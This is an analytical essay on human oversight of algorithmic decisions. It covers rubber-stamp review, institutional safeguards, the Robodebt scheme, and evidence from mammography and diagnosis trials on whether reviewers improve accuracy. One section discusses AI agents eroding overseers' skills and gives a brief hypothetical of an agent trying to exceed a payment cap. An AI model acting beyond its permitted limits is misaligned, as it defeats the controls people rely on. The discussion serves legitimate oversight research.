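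Tasioulas responds to the complaint that he compares real machines with ideal judges. He says that human judges can at least explain their decisions and answer for them, even if they don't always do so, and that this gives people something to hope for. That hope does little to help a defendant who faces a bad judge today. Tasioulas is more convincing when he says that nobody can settle the matter for all cases at once, and that people must weigh the gains and losses of each proposed use separately.

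### A person who only repeats the output

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan by Nevada officials to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool would analyse the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a result. A human referee would sign the decision if they agreed. If they disagreed, they would revise it, and the state's employment department would investigate the discrepancy.

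A referee who spends 35 hours a week on rulings would finish about 12 at the old pace and 420 at five minutes each, which would help people waiting for money. But a person reading 250 words a minute can read only 1,250 words in five minutes, or about eight minutes of speech. Unless the referee also ran the hearing, they can't know what the claimant said in it. They also can't honestly answer for the reasons, because they had no time to test them. And since only disagreement leads to an investigation, a busy referee has a reason to agree.

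The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that merely having a person in the process does not amount to meaningful human involvement. Crick (2026), a British government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Human rights in the loop* that the person affected also needs to know that AI was involved, understand the reasons for the decision and have an effective way to challenge it.

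For anyone who values human decisions for their own sake, token human review is worse than openly replacing the person with AI. The claimant gets no hearing, no real reasons and no mercy from the review, and the reviewer's signature leads her to believe that a person judged her case.

### What the people affected prefer

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested whether applicants want human involvement only because it fixes mistakes. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather be judged by. To measure the effect of each feature separately, the researchers randomly varied six of them, including who decided and how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected.

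| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 points |
| A human will review a rejection again | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 points |
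| The applicant gets a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 points |

Human involvement therefore affected people's choices about as much as preventing the wrongful rejection of 20 in every 100 qualified applicants. The value of an appeal changed by less than 3 points between the lowest and highest error rates, within the margin of uncertainty, even though the system made three times as many errors at the highest rate. If people valued an appeal only for correcting errors, its value should have risen. The values of the opt-out and the audit were also stable, to within 5 points. The researchers could not rule out a larger change in the value of human involvement, but they found no support for the idea that this value rises with errors.

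These results fit the view that people value procedure partly for its own sake, but they don't prove it. Participants didn't know how well the second review worked, and some may have assumed that a company with a careless system would also handle appeals carelessly. They were also choosing between imaginary systems, with no job at stake.

Other studies suggest that the preference depends on the task. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2018 online experiment in the United States in which people judged human and algorithmic decisions about work assignments and schedules as similarly fair, but thought algorithms less fair for hiring and for evaluating employees. Borrowers may care less than job seekers about whether a person is involved. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which rejected borrowers gave more weight to the type and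 speed of a review than to who carried it out.

None of this settles the moral question, because people can feel fairly treated when they are not. In the hiring experiment, people liked having AI screen applicants before a human decided almost as much as having a human decide on every applicant, even though no human considers the applicants the AI screens out. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which people rated a decision as fairer when they had a say, even if they spoke too late to change anything. A company could exploit this by having kind staff hear appeals that they have no power to grant.

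Preferences can also change, and Huq suggests that what seems dehumanising now may seem ordinary to our children. The argument from preference would then disappear, but the argument from answerability would remain, since people can be content with a system in which nobody answers to them. Tasioulas treats the preference for human decision-makers as a clue to something valuable. He discusses a psychologist's report that offenders wanted a human judge even though they knew that a human might make more errors, though the psychologist herself preferred the algorithm. How people wish to be treated is surely relevant to how an organisation should treat them, but it can't show whether a given arrangement meets those wishes.

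### Dismissing a courier and assigning a delivery

Take a courier company that uses one AI system to assign 20,000 deliveries a day and to recommend which couriers to dismiss. The arguments lead to different arrangements for the two tasks:

| What the courier may be owed | Dismissal | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| A hearing | a meeting before the decision, where she can explain that she was late because of hospital visits | a way to decline the job, for instance because the parcel won't fit her van |
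| True reasons | the evidence that the manager relied on | a published rule, such as "nearest free courier" |
| Someone who answers | the manager who decided | a named head of operations who answers for the system |
| Discretion | a manager who may keep her despite the rule | rarely needed |
| Respect | the manager tells her in person | little at stake, since one delivery is no verdict on her |

For dismissals, the company needs sign-off by a manager who has met the courier and can refuse the AI's recommendation. The law in California and the EU has moved in the same direction. At three hours each, 50 dismissals a year would take 150 hours of a manager's time. Signing off on deliveries, at one minute each, would take 333 hours a day and give the couriers almost nothing they value. It is better to let AI make those decisions, within standing rules and with a named person in charge.

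The contrast no longer holds if the effects of the assignments accumulate, as they can for Grab's drivers. If the system gradually cuts a courier from 100 deliveries a week to 40, she may have to leave even though nobody decided to dismiss her. The company could prevent this by requiring a manager to speak to any courier whose work falls by half for a month, and by giving that manager the power to restore the lost work.

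## The view that safeguards belong with the institution

The courier company's manager can restore lost work only if she notices that a courier is no longer getting jobs, has time to ask why and is allowed to overrule the system. Her employer decides whether those conditions are met. Some critics of human oversight therefore think the law is wrong to make the individual overseer its main safeguard. They would require the organisation to show that a system is fit to use, check its results and stop it when it does harm. They would treat a person's signature on each decision as a supplement at best.

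### Asking people to do what they can't

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes this case in detail. Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that cover algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that they all assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that most research suggests people can't do this reliably.

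He thinks the job of overseeing an algorithm is itself the problem. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is good is harder than making one. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

Green also argues that human oversight does harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they exercised their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, since the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to show judges a score that may never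 change a sentence. He thinks the court should have pursued its doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness instead of trusting judges to make up for the flaws.

The reviewer also makes a convenient scapegoat. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the system blamed its operators too. Yet the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated properly, but the chief and the suppliers had put such a system into use.

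Better reviewers would not meet all of Green's objections. He wants police facial recognition banned even if it becomes accurate, because he objects to the surveillance as well as the false matches.

### Permission before use

Green wants agencies to get permission in two stages before they use an algorithm. He does not want the algorithm to run without people.

The agency begins by writing a report that justifies using the algorithm at all. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the report covers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed tests of accuracy and fairness for the task, and outsiders can inspect its code and training data.

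| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | mainly or only the algorithm | mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | only people |

In this grid, higher stakes raise the standard of proof the algorithm must meet, whereas Singapore's grid has a separate axis for harm. A lender could automate small top-up loans that follow a fixed rule, but its staff would decide a bereaved borrower's request for more time, however well the software predicts defaults.

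Green presumes that human oversight doesn't work, so an agency that wants people to work with an algorithm must show by experiment that the algorithm improves their decisions and that they can oversee it. Green suggests testing members of the public first, because this is quick and carries little risk, and then the staff who would use the system. After launch, the agency should keep tracking overrides, for instance to check for racial disparities.

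The public or an elected body then decides whether to allow the system. Green models this step on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Departments publish a report on the technology's uses and effects, which the council discusses in public before voting. If something later goes wrong, people can ask why leaders adopted the system as well as why a clerk missed an error.

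### Distrust and defined roles

Crick connects Green's criticism with Johann Laux's idea of "institutionalised distrust", which shifts attention from the reviewer to the incentives, information and capacity around them. Laux takes the idea from democratic theory. People can trust a government partly because elections, courts and fixed terms guard against incompetent or self-interested officeholders. He would apply similar safeguards to the people who oversee AI. Public bodies would justify the oversight they propose, rotate their auditors, have groups make some decisions, divide powers between institutions and give people who are harmed a way to complain or sue. These measures can conflict. Rotating auditors every two years makes them harder to capture, but they may leave just as they have learned how the system works.

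In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) explain how lawmakers end up with a reviewer who has no clear job. A lawmaker sees that an algorithm lacks an ability people have and adds a person, as if the strengths of the two simply added up. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". They want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of people and machines, and to decide what role the person should play.

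The roles they list include correcting errors, keeping a service running when the system fails, justifying decisions, protecting dignity and being accountable. The lender has to support each role differently. An officer who corrects errors needs the bank statements and enough time to read them. One who takes over during a breakdown needs regular practice at judging loans unaided. One who is accountable for refusals should be senior enough to change the policy. A junior officer with 400 files to clear can't do any of these jobs well.

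### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person must meet to reduce a system's risks:

- causal power, meaning that the person can change the system or its effects
- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough to recognise the risk and what would avert it
- self-control, meaning that they can choose an action and carry it out, which someone exhausted or numb with boredom may be unable to do
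- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk and have no conflicting interest

The first three together amount to moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues summarise their view as

Effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

By this standard, a lender can't fairly blame an officer who had 36 seconds and a bare score for missing an error, because she lacked the knowledge that responsibility requires. The lender can turn each condition into a requirement for its software or its staffing:

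| Condition | How it could fail at the lender | What the lender should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Power | the refusal goes out before the officer's override registers | a hold on letters, and authority to override without a manager's consent |
| Knowledge | the screen shows only a score | the original documents, lending experience and training on the system's known errors |
| Self-control | the officer reads near-identical files for eight hours | breaks, varied work and fewer files per shift |
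| Motives | the officer earns a bonus for speed and must write a report after every override | pay that doesn't depend on speed, and equal paperwork for agreeing and overriding |

Sterz and colleagues note that someone who must do paperwork to explain every override may stop overriding. They share Baum and Laux's worry about people with two roles. A hiring manager whose job is to find the best candidates may resist correcting an unfair shortlist if that means interviewing people who look weaker on paper.

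Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful than Green about human oversight. They read the evidence as mixed and cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors. But they leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because this varies with the task. A lender could meet every requirement in the table and still find that its officers miss most mistakes, so it would also need to run the kind of experiment Green proposes.

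### Agents that wear down their overseers

Even a well-designed job can get harder to do over time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that current AI agents erode the skills their overseers need. They build on an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. People who use agents spend less time looking for evidence and weighing it themselves. Newcomers may never learn a task well enough to supervise an agent doing it. Some experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. If developers train new models on these users' feedback, poor oversight could make the models worse too.

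This is a position paper, and some of its evidence on lasting damage is preliminary. Its remedies are largely institutional. It recommends that developers build in pauses and provide screens that help people regain their understanding of what the agent is doing. It also recommends that employers rotate overseers, teach them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skill in the underlying work. A lender could have each officer decide 30 files a month without AI, which would also show whether their unaided accuracy was declining.

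Mitchell and her co-authors also raise a problem for Green. They say that tests before use cannot cover everything an agent might do, because nobody can list all its possible sequences of actions, and that thorough testing costs too much for most deployers. They conclude that people must supervise agents while the agents run. If they are right about both problems, agents need constant supervision from people whose skills the agents erode. The best response is probably to limit what the agent can do. If a lender securely caps the agent's payments at €500, it has to test the cap, but not every way the agent might try to pay out €50,000.

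### Checks that don't need a reviewer on every case

The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights has moved in a similar direction, finding in September 2026 that a person's "mere presence" is not enough. According to Crick, it wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. It also recommends advance approval for high-risk systems, and complains that powerful technology companies can pass liability to organisations that use their products. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, calls for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. The campaign group Privacy International reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the government's deadline to respond has passed with no commitments.

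A lender can adopt checks of this kind without waiting for a new law. Before launch, it can have officers decide old applications with and without the system's recommendation, plant errors in some of them, and set a pass mark in advance. After launch, it can count refusals, overrides and successful appeals for each type of applicant, and investigate when a figure crosses a fixed limit. It can also give an outside auditor access to its files and the right to publish its findings.

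Green objects that a right to human review after the decision relies on people who have already been harmed to request it, and many of them don't know about the right or can't use it. The lender should therefore pay for trained reviewers and for independent advisers who help applicants make their case.

Somebody also needs the authority to switch the system off, and that person shouldn't have lending targets to meet. The lender must keep enough skilled officers to process loans by hand while the system is off. Otherwise, switching it off would stop all lending, and nobody will want to do it.

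### Would they have stopped Robodebt?

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the scheme relied on annual figures from the tax office. It spread the annual income evenly across fortnights, compared the average with what the person had reported, and demanded that they repay any apparent overpayment unless they could disprove it.

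Suppose a woman earned A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and spent the other 13 fortnights on benefits, correctly reporting no income. Her average income over the year is A$650 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, this average makes it seem that she was overpaid by A$275 in each fortnight on benefits. She is billed A$3,575 for the 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing.

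The government raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 430,000 people. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "crude and cruel" and neither fair nor legal.

Before the scheme, staff investigated about 20,000 income discrepancies a year. At its height, the scheme sent out about that many letters a week. One explanation is that the government took people out of the process, but sign-off would have helped only if the reviewers had been free to question the averaging method. An officer who obtained the woman's payslips would have seen that she owed nothing, but one told only to check the calculation would have found it correct and signed. Staff worked through many of the early cases by hand, and averaging produced false debts then too.

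An honest test before launch would probably have stopped the scheme. If officials had tried averaging on a few hundred old cases with known payslips, they would have seen it fail for people with irregular work, who are common among benefit claimants. A public justification would also have had to give the legal basis. In late 2014 government lawyers had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal to Cabinet left out the warning. Under Green's procedure, welfare lawyers could have challenged the plan before the first letter went out.

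Monitoring did produce a warning. In early 2017 the department acknowledged that about one in five people who received an initial letter owed nothing. It could say this showed the process was working, since those people had cleared themselves. A limit set beforehand, such as a pause if more than 5% of letters were mistaken, would have made that argument harder to make.

Outside scrutiny also failed. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, mainly recommended clearer communication and more help for recipients. The Ombudsman's report did not settle whether averaging was legal, and the Royal Commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office.

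From March 2017, some people won their appeals because members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that an average did not prove a debt. The department went on averaging other people's incomes. Few of them could learn of the rulings, because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level and the department did not challenge the rulings at a higher level, where a decision would have been public. The government gave way in November 2019, when it faced a Federal Court test case that Victoria Legal Aid had brought for Deanna Amato. Publicly funded legal help therefore stopped the scheme, but only after four years.

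Ministers and senior officials could have stopped Robodebt at any time, but they were also counting on the savings. An outside body with the power to suspend it could have acted on the first tribunal rulings. Of all the checks, a published test before launch would have had the best chance of preventing the harm. Appeal rulings that bound the department in every similar case could have ended it about two and a half years earlier.

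### Late discoveries and gentle audits

Institutional checks usually find an injustice only after several people have suffered it. Suppose the lender makes 10,000 decisions a month and audits 300 at random. If a fault affects 1% of applicants, the first month's sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but by then the fault has harmed 100 people. If it affects 1 in 1,000, the chance is only 26% a month. The auditors will need about four months on average to come across a case, and by then the fault will have harmed about 40 people. These figures assume that the auditors recognise the fault when they see it.

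Supporters can reply that sign-off protects these people only if officers notice the fault. If officers catch one such case in twenty, 38 of the 40 applicants still get the wrong decision. Even when the lender discovers a fault late, it can search its past decisions for the same fault and correct them without waiting for complaints. Australia's department could have done this in 2017. But a later correction can't give a family back a home that the lender has already sold, so a careful check beforehand is still worth having for decisions of that kind, provided tests show it works.

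Self-audit is a harder problem, because an organisation that wants to keep its system can choose an easy test, a friendly auditor or a narrow question. Green relies on public approval to prevent this, and Laux on rotation, divided powers and the courts. These are sensible precautions, but Green demands evidence that human oversight works and offers no similar evidence for public review. He presents the Cambridge ordinance as a model without showing that it has prevented any harm, and councillors may understand an algorithm no better than the officials who use it. Institutional safeguards should have to pass tests too. For example, an organisation could plant a known fault in a trial version of its system and see how long its auditors take to find it.

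Green's proposal is also easier to apply to a government than to a private lender, which has no voters or council to ask. In Britain, the regulator that the Joint Committee wants could partly fill that role. Until then, a lender that wants outsiders to trust its audit could let a consumer group choose the auditor and agree in advance to publish the findings.

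## Whether a human reviewer makes decisions more accurate

Green would require organisations to prove by experiment that their reviewers improve decisions. Researchers have run many experiments on people and AI working together, mostly in medicine, but not all of these experiments compared the same things.

Suppose a lender's officers are right on 85% of applications when they work alone, its AI system is right on 90%, and officers who see the system's recommendation are right on 88%. A study comparing the officers with and without the system would find that AI helps them, even though their decisions are still less accurate than the system's own. A lender deciding whether to keep officer sign-off needs the comparison with the system alone. The largest medical studies rarely include that comparison, because a doctor still reads every case in them.

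### The Swedish screening trial

Breast-screening programmes in Europe usually have two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether programmes using AI could send most mammograms to just one radiologist without missing more cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in *The Lancet*.

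Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups, and later excluded 19. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other group, an AI system scored each scan for risk, sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening catches, and specificity is the share of women without cancer it correctly clears. The counts in the table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

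| | AI and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also did 44% less reading. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader, so each scan was read 1.1 times on average instead of twice.

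The trial did not establish that the AI arrangement reduced interval cancers, though news coverage often reported a 12% fall. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that the AI arrangement was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly passed that test. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports a difference of 0.21 cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer invasive ones (75 against 89), but the researchers present these counts only as description.

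The evidence for the rise in sensitivity is stronger, but it also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the standard group, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so much of the remaining difference of 65 probably consists of cancers still undetected in the standard group when the study ended. Some would have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

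At least one radiologist read every scan in both groups, and Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals. It supports a new division of work, in which the AI determines how many radiologists read each scan and the radiologists still interpret it. For about nine scans in ten, the programme could drop the second radiologist without losing accuracy, as long as the first had the AI's help. The trial can't show whether the first radiologist was also necessary. Nor can it separate the benefit of sorting the scans from the benefit of marking them. It used experienced radiologists, one AI system and one type of mammography machine.

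### Replacing one of two radiologists

A screening programme can also replace one of its two radiologists with AI on some or all scans, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, tested replacing one radiologist on every scan. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the same scans, and the radiologists did not see the AI's result, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. If any of the three flagged a scan, a panel of radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

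Because all three read every scan, the researchers could work out how many cancers each combination would have sent to the panel. Dembrower and colleagues published the counts for 55,581 women in 2023:

| Who reads the scan first | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |
| AI alone | 246 |

The AI flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists missed, and at least one radiologist flagged 23 that the AI missed. Adding one radiologist to the AI raised the number of cancers detected from 246 to 261, a 6% increase. This is one of the few direct measurements of what a person adds to a medical AI system in real use.

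Under the study's rule, adding a reader could never lower the number of cancers found, because any one reader could send a scan to the panel. A bad reader would instead cause needless recalls. One radiologist with AI had 4% fewer recalls than two radiologists, according to Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The label "AI alone" is slightly misleading, since a human panel still made the final decision on every scan that the AI flagged.

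### A German study of voluntary use

Eisemann and colleagues ran PRAIM, a much larger study inside Germany's national programme, with more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists were responsible for every scan, and each could choose scan by scan whether to use AI-supported software.

The AI tagged the least suspicious scans "normal" before anyone opened them. For the most suspicious scans, it showed nothing until the radiologist had assessed them. If the radiologist found nothing suspicious, the AI displayed an alert that marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look.

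With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. They also recalled slightly fewer women. More than half of the increase was in early cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue and might never do so. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

Eisemann and colleagues also recorded what the AI and the radiologists each caught that the other had passed over:

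| | A radiologist doubts a "normal" tag | An AI alert changes a radiologist's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Scans sent on | 8,032 | 1,077 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 541 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 204 |
| Recalls for each cancer | 95 | 2.7 |

The AI reviewed the radiologists far more efficiently than they reviewed the AI. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the 57% of scans tagged "normal", detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower.

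That calculation is the best argument in these studies for automating part of a medical task, but it probably understates what people can add. The radiologists knew that the AI had tagged these scans "normal", and they spent 16 seconds or less on half of them. Someone reading the same scans without the tag might have found more than 20 cancers. The researchers also had not yet followed the women long enough to count the cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

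Another weakness of PRAIM is that, unlike the Swedish trial, it did not assign scans at random. Some radiologists used the AI software for the "normal" scans and switched to their old software for the rest, so the comparison group ended up with more of the suspicious scans. Before any correction, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the comparison group 6.0, a difference of only 8%. The AI group also had more recalls, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4.

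The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to scans that were about as likely to land in either group, judging by which radiologists read them and how the AI had tagged them. The correction more than doubled the gain in detection and changed a rise in recalls to a slight fall. This was reasonable because the known bias worked against the AI and several alternative methods gave similar results. But weighting can only correct for what the researchers recorded. If radiologists tended to open the AI software when they were fresh, or when a scan looked easy in some way the tag did not capture, part of the gain would come from that habit, not the AI.

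Denmark's results point the same way. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. The amount of reading also fell by a third. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, points out that these other studies were not randomised either.

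### Experiments up to 2023

Outside screening, the usual reference is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. It pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so it describes people working with systems that are now old.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and results varied widely between experiments. The losses came in tasks where people had to decide something, such as whether a review was fake. Combinations did better in tasks where people created something, such as a piece of text. But only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks, and the average gain in them could have been due to chance.

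Relative skill mattered as well. Where people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. Where the AI was better, adding people tended to lower its accuracy. Simple arithmetic helps to explain why. Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *f* the share of those that the reviewer fixes, and *s* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. A reviewer raises accuracy only if

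*e* × *f* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

If a lender's system gets 10% of 10,000 applications wrong, officers who correct 30% of the mistakes fix 300 decisions. If they also wrongly overturn 2% of the correct decisions, they spoil 180, so accuracy rises by 1.2 percentage points. If the lender then buys a better system that gets only 4% wrong, the same officers, working at the same rates, fix 120 decisions and spoil 192. Accuracy falls by 0.7 points because the officers have fewer mistakes to correct and more correct decisions to overturn.

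### Newer models

Stronger models have made it harder for people to improve accuracy across a whole task, but people can still help on selected cases. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built an AI system that searches the web to check factual sentences written by Google's Gemini models. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among several people.

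The researchers then gave people only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and people were right on 71.3%, so using the human answers for them raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could see the evidence the AI had found, but not its verdict, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them rely on the AI too much.

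These gains required several people per sentence, and few lenders would pay for that many people per loan. As people got better at the task with practice, the evidence stopped helping them and the AI's verdicts began to do harm. The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues suggests that the room for improvement also shrinks as models improve.

In medicine, a model's advantage over doctors can disappear when a doctor uses the model. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, half of them able to consult GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. Doctors with GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial used only six cases, and the doctors were free to ignore the model, so it is not an exact test of sign-off. Still, the 16-point gap between GPT-4 alone and the doctors who used it is evidence against assuming that a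 doctor with a good model must be at least as accurate as the model.

Sánchez suggests that this trial differed from the screening studies because the AI's output was harder for a person to check. A radiologist can check a marked area on a scan by looking at it, but a doctor checking a fluent written diagnosis has to do much of the work of making one. This explanation is plausible, and Green makes a similar complaint, but the trial did not test it.

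The gap between doctors and AI, each working alone, has since widened. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a study in which an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, against 55% for physicians. In October 2026 *Science* published a Microsoft study that found a much larger gap. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, uses a language model to simulate a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, look for evidence against them and choose tests.

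An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains how the cases work. The doctor or the AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. A second AI system answers from the patient's record, and a third compares the diagnosis with the real one.

The benchmark has 304 hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 records of emergency admissions. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnosed 83.2% of the hard cases correctly, while generalist physicians with reference materials got 36.1% right. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. Physicians without references scored 22% on the hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on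 Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

A hospital could not expect the same gap on its wards. The journal picks cases for being difficult and instructive, and a generalist would normally send such patients to a specialist, whom Microsoft did not test. Nobody in the simulation examines a patient. In the 2025 version, if a doctor ordered a test that the real patient never had, the software made up a plausible result. Every hard case also ends with the diagnosis of an illness, so those cases provide little evidence of how often the AI would find an illness in someone who is well.

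A more basic limit for a hospital choosing an oversight arrangement is that the doctors and the AI worked separately. A physician who would solve only 36% of these cases could still be a useful reviewer if she can recognise a wrong diagnosis, but she could also overturn many correct ones. The scores don't measure how often she would do either. Microsoft plans a study of real patients with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but it too will compare the AI's assessments with physicians' independent ones. A hospital would also need to test physicians who see the AI's diagnosis and can change it.

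### When a reviewer adds accuracy

Reviewers are most useful when they have information that the system lacks. In the GPT-4 trial, the doctors had little to add because they worked from the same written cases as GPT-4 and had no patient to examine. Similarly, a loan officer adds little by rereading the file that the system has already processed, but can learn something new by phoning the applicant's employer. This matches the model by Amin and colleagues.

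A reviewer must also be about as good as the system on the cases under review. Screening meets this condition better than most tasks. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that AI beat radiologists in laboratory-style reading tests but roughly matched them in comparisons with past readings from real screening programmes. Reviewers can also lose skill after AI is introduced. In a Polish study that Sánchez reviews, 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study compared only the three months before the change with the three months after, so other factors could explain the drop.

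There is less evidence on the effect of time, since none of the screening studies varied how long radiologists had. In PRAIM, radiologists typically spent 99 seconds on scans for which the AI had an alert ready and 30 seconds on scans it could not classify confidently. The extra looks found 204 cancers. Reviewers probably correct fewer errors when they have little time, and their attention may weaken when they have hundreds of cases to approve.

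Finally, the reviewer's mistakes must differ from the system's, and seeing the system's answer first can lead the reviewer to repeat its mistakes. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, ten British screening radiologists read 60 scans with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for the cancers that the AI had missed was 71% without prompts and 39% with them, apparently because the absence of a prompt reassured them.

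Wrong suggestions had a similar effect in an experiment with 27 radiologists, who thought the suggestions came from a new AI product. The most experienced group rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestions were correct and 46% when they were wrong. The least experienced group fell from 80% to 20%. Both experiments contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see, so accuracy may not drop by the same amount in practice. In a third experiment, even doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice.

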